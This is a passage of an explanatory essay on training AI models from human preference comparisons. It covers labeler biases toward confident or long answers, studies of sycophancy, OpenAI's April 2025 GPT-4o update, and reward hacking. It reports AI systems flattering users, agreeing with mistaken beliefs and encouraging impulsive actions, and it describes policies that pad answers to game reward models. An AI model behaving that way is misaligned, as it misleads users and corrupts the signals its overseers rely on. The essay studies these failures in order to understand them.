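Developers can reduce the cost by specifying part of the score themselves. A program can count heads and tails, a classifier can record which side each speech takes, and the reward for a set can be the average quality of its outputs plus a bonus for variety. Developers can get the quality scores from the labelers' existing comparisons. To set the size of the bonus, though, they would still have to ask people how much quality they would give up for more variety.

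## What a labeler's choice measures

If people's preferences have all the structure a score requires, and a reward model reproduces labelers' choices exactly, then training produces the outputs that labelers choose. Whether those outputs are good depends on why labelers choose them.

A user might write, "I'm putting my savings into my friend's restaurant. Write him a message to say I'm in." The model could respond in four ways.

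| Output | Favored by |
|---|---|
| A warm, polished message that also promises more money next year | The labeler, after a quick reading |
| A message that accepts if there is a written agreement | The labeler, with full information |
| "I'm in! Beers on Friday?" | The user |
| A question about whether the user could afford to lose the money | The user's own interests |

A labeler who skims the polished message misses its promise of more money. With enough time and all the facts, the labeler would choose the message that asks for a written agreement, because it is sensible and still does what the user requested. The user wants the casual message, because the two friends always write to each other that way. But the question would do the user the most good, because the restaurant is losing money and the user doesn't know it.

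If labelers skim, the reward model gives the polished message the highest score. Hiring more labelers wouldn't remove an error that most of them make in the same direction. It would average out random noise, such as the inconsistency in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), where ten people rejudged some pairs after three days and preferred the same output only 68% of the time.

### Confident and long answers

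*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone makes mistakes harder to spot. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

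| Style | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of outputs | 12.5% of outputs |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their percentages are rough. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so lack of access to information doesn't explain the errors they missed.

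A separate group rated the outputs' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the outputs sounded. Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings. People also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people vote on chatbots' answers, similarly suggests that some users may go by length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully.

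Even expert labelers don't necessarily choose based on what matters most. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, collected comparisons of medical answers from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. In 46.0% of comparisons, the clinician rated their preferred answer no better on harmlessness. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

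Most of that 46.0% consists of ties, however. The preferred answer had a lower harmlessness rating in only 4.0% of comparisons and a higher one in 54.0%, so when the ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because a clinician who likes an answer may also rate it as safer. Hosking and colleagues found a similar effect in crowdworkers, who reported more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

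Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with scores of 0.588 and 0.551 on a measure of fit. They call the first three "surface" features. But an answer that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction is incomplete in a way that matters, so this result doesn't show that clinicians were misled by superficial qualities.

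Language models that replace human labelers can also favor longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested three models on 50 pairs of answers in which the longer version added detail but no new facts. All three favored the longer versions, with bias scores of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, where 0 means no preference. When the longer answer was more complete, the models chose it 88% to 100% of the time, so they evidently responded to both length and content.

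### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied whether it originates in labelers' choices. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and then predicted labelers' choices from those features. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also helped predict choices, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

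"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a sycophantic reply, which convincingly endorsed the misconception, higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts according to a similar reward model.

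Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They couldn't look anything up, and they weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs. Their errors therefore probably came more from being unable to tell which reply was true than from liking to be agreed with.

Newer evidence suggests that labelers' preference for agreement is weaker and less uniform than this might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They had a language model assess how strongly each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim deserved support. In one check, its ratings matched the majority human judgment on 92% of 299 examples. In the table, the gap is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable,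 minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in all pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap for mistaken claims about moral or personal matters | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

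The gap for mistaken moral and personal claims is much larger in Chatbot Arena than in the other datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only imagined having written the prompts. People may find it harder to prefer a correction when the mistake is their own, though the datasets differ in other ways, including the models that wrote the answers.

Training can amplify a modest preference for agreement. When two HH-RLHF answers differed in agreeableness, labelers preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a reward gap of about 0.35. If a reward model learned to give agreement a bonus of that size, training with β = 0.1 would raise the probability of an agreeable answer, relative to an otherwise equal one, by a factor of about 35. Much of the labelers' preference comes from cases where agreement is appropriate,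 but a reward model that can't detect when the user is wrong may give the bonus in those cases too.

An answer that people rate highly may leave them worse off. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants considered hypothetical conflicts with other people and received a sycophantic or non-sycophantic response from an AI system. Those who received the sycophantic response rated its quality higher (by 0.63 points) and were more willing to use the system again (by 0.82 points). They were also more convinced that they were in the right (by 2.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 1.34 points). Repairing a relationship isn't always good for someone, but a reward model trained on the quality ratings would favor the sycophantic response even when it is.

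### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. The company explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this signal and other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

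OpenAI didn't publish the weights, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If it has 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, so training favors flattery even though neither signal has changed.

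Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to release the update. The user trial couldn't independently check the thumbs signal, because both measured whether people liked the answers.

OpenAI completed the release on April 25. On April 27 it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's initial explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

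OpenAI initially promised, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to adjust its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Its later account mostly describes changes to how it approves models. OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even if user trials went well. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It didn't say it would stop using thumbs data, which it considers often useful.

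### The outputs that optimization finds

A reward model can match labelers' choices on ordinary outputs and still fail badly in training, because training searches for the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose one output in 100 is fluent nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else, and the model ranks all other outputs correctly. It is right on about 98% of randomly chosen pairs. But best-of-n selection with n = 500 returns nonsense 99% of the time, because the 500 outputs almost always include some. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) found that a small Bradley–Terry reward model picked the better answer in 76.4% of a benchmark's easy pairs, but in only 33.6% of pairs where the worse answer was longer and better formatted, below the 50% expected from guessing. A policy trained with this reward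 model could raise its score by padding its answers.

Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained policy's outputs and use them to correct the reward model. This works for flaws that labelers notice, such as obvious padding, but not for false statements they find convincing, because labelers will favor those in the new comparisons too.

Sharma and colleagues showed that choosing the reply with the highest reward can favor convincing falsehoods even when truthful replies are available. They instructed a model to be sycophantic and generated 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Always preferring truthful replies reduced this to about 25%, so for roughly half of these misconceptions the reward model scored a sycophantic reply above a truthful one.

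### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that human preferences would be the wrong target even if developers could measure them perfectly. One reason they give is that preferences leave out much of what people value. A person might reject the polished message to the restaurant owner because it is reckless or because it is insincere. Each word both describes and criticizes the message, and the two words would apply to different messages in the future. A comparison records only which message the person chose, so a reward model has to infer the reason.

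Their other main objection is that rational choice theory requires preferences to be consistent but includes no test of which preferences are acceptable. Someone who always wants flattery, or always wants help deceiving others, can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. A developer therefore needs a further standard to decide which preferences a model should serve.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these norms. A good financial adviser asks whether a client can afford to lose the money, even if the client would rather not be asked. By that standard, the output that asks this question is the best of the four about the restaurant.

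This proposal changes what labelers should judge, but it still allows a reward function, since R(s; p) could measure how well an output meets the norms. Someone would still have to decide whether the question about losing money is prudent or patronizing, and that judgment can be wrong, just as a preference can.

Written values, even admirable ones, can also encourage sycophancy if the grading criteria based on them are badly written. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on them. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on criteria that played down the same values. The researchers had selected values that were likely to have this effect, and randomly selected values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes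 reduced it.

Defenders of learning from choices can reply that developers can observe choices, unlike what is good for a user, and can improve the conditions under which people choose. They could give labelers more time, require them to check facts, hire experts or point out possible errors. Replacing comparisons with rubrics, which list detailed criteria, may not help. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which covers legal work, comparisons identified the better outputs more reliably than rubrics did and took a median of 1.92 minutes, compared with 4.73 for rubrics. But people making comparisons still preferred the better output only 66.9% of the time.

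This is a good reply to the worry about quick readings, because a labeler who has time to read the whole polished message will notice the promise of more money. But extra information about the outputs won't give the labeler the user's taste for casual messages. Asking users would solve that problem, so there is good reason to collect thumbs-up data. But the GPT-4o update showed that relying more on what users like can produce answers that are worse for them.

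A developer could ask users to rate a response again later, when they know more about its consequences. The person who invested in the restaurant might give a very different rating after a year. Such ratings would be slow and expensive to collect, and luck would affect them, since a restaurant that was losing money might recover. They also would not settle how far a developer should put a user's interests ahead of the user's wishes. If the user knows the restaurant is losing money and still wants to help a friend, the model should probably write the message.
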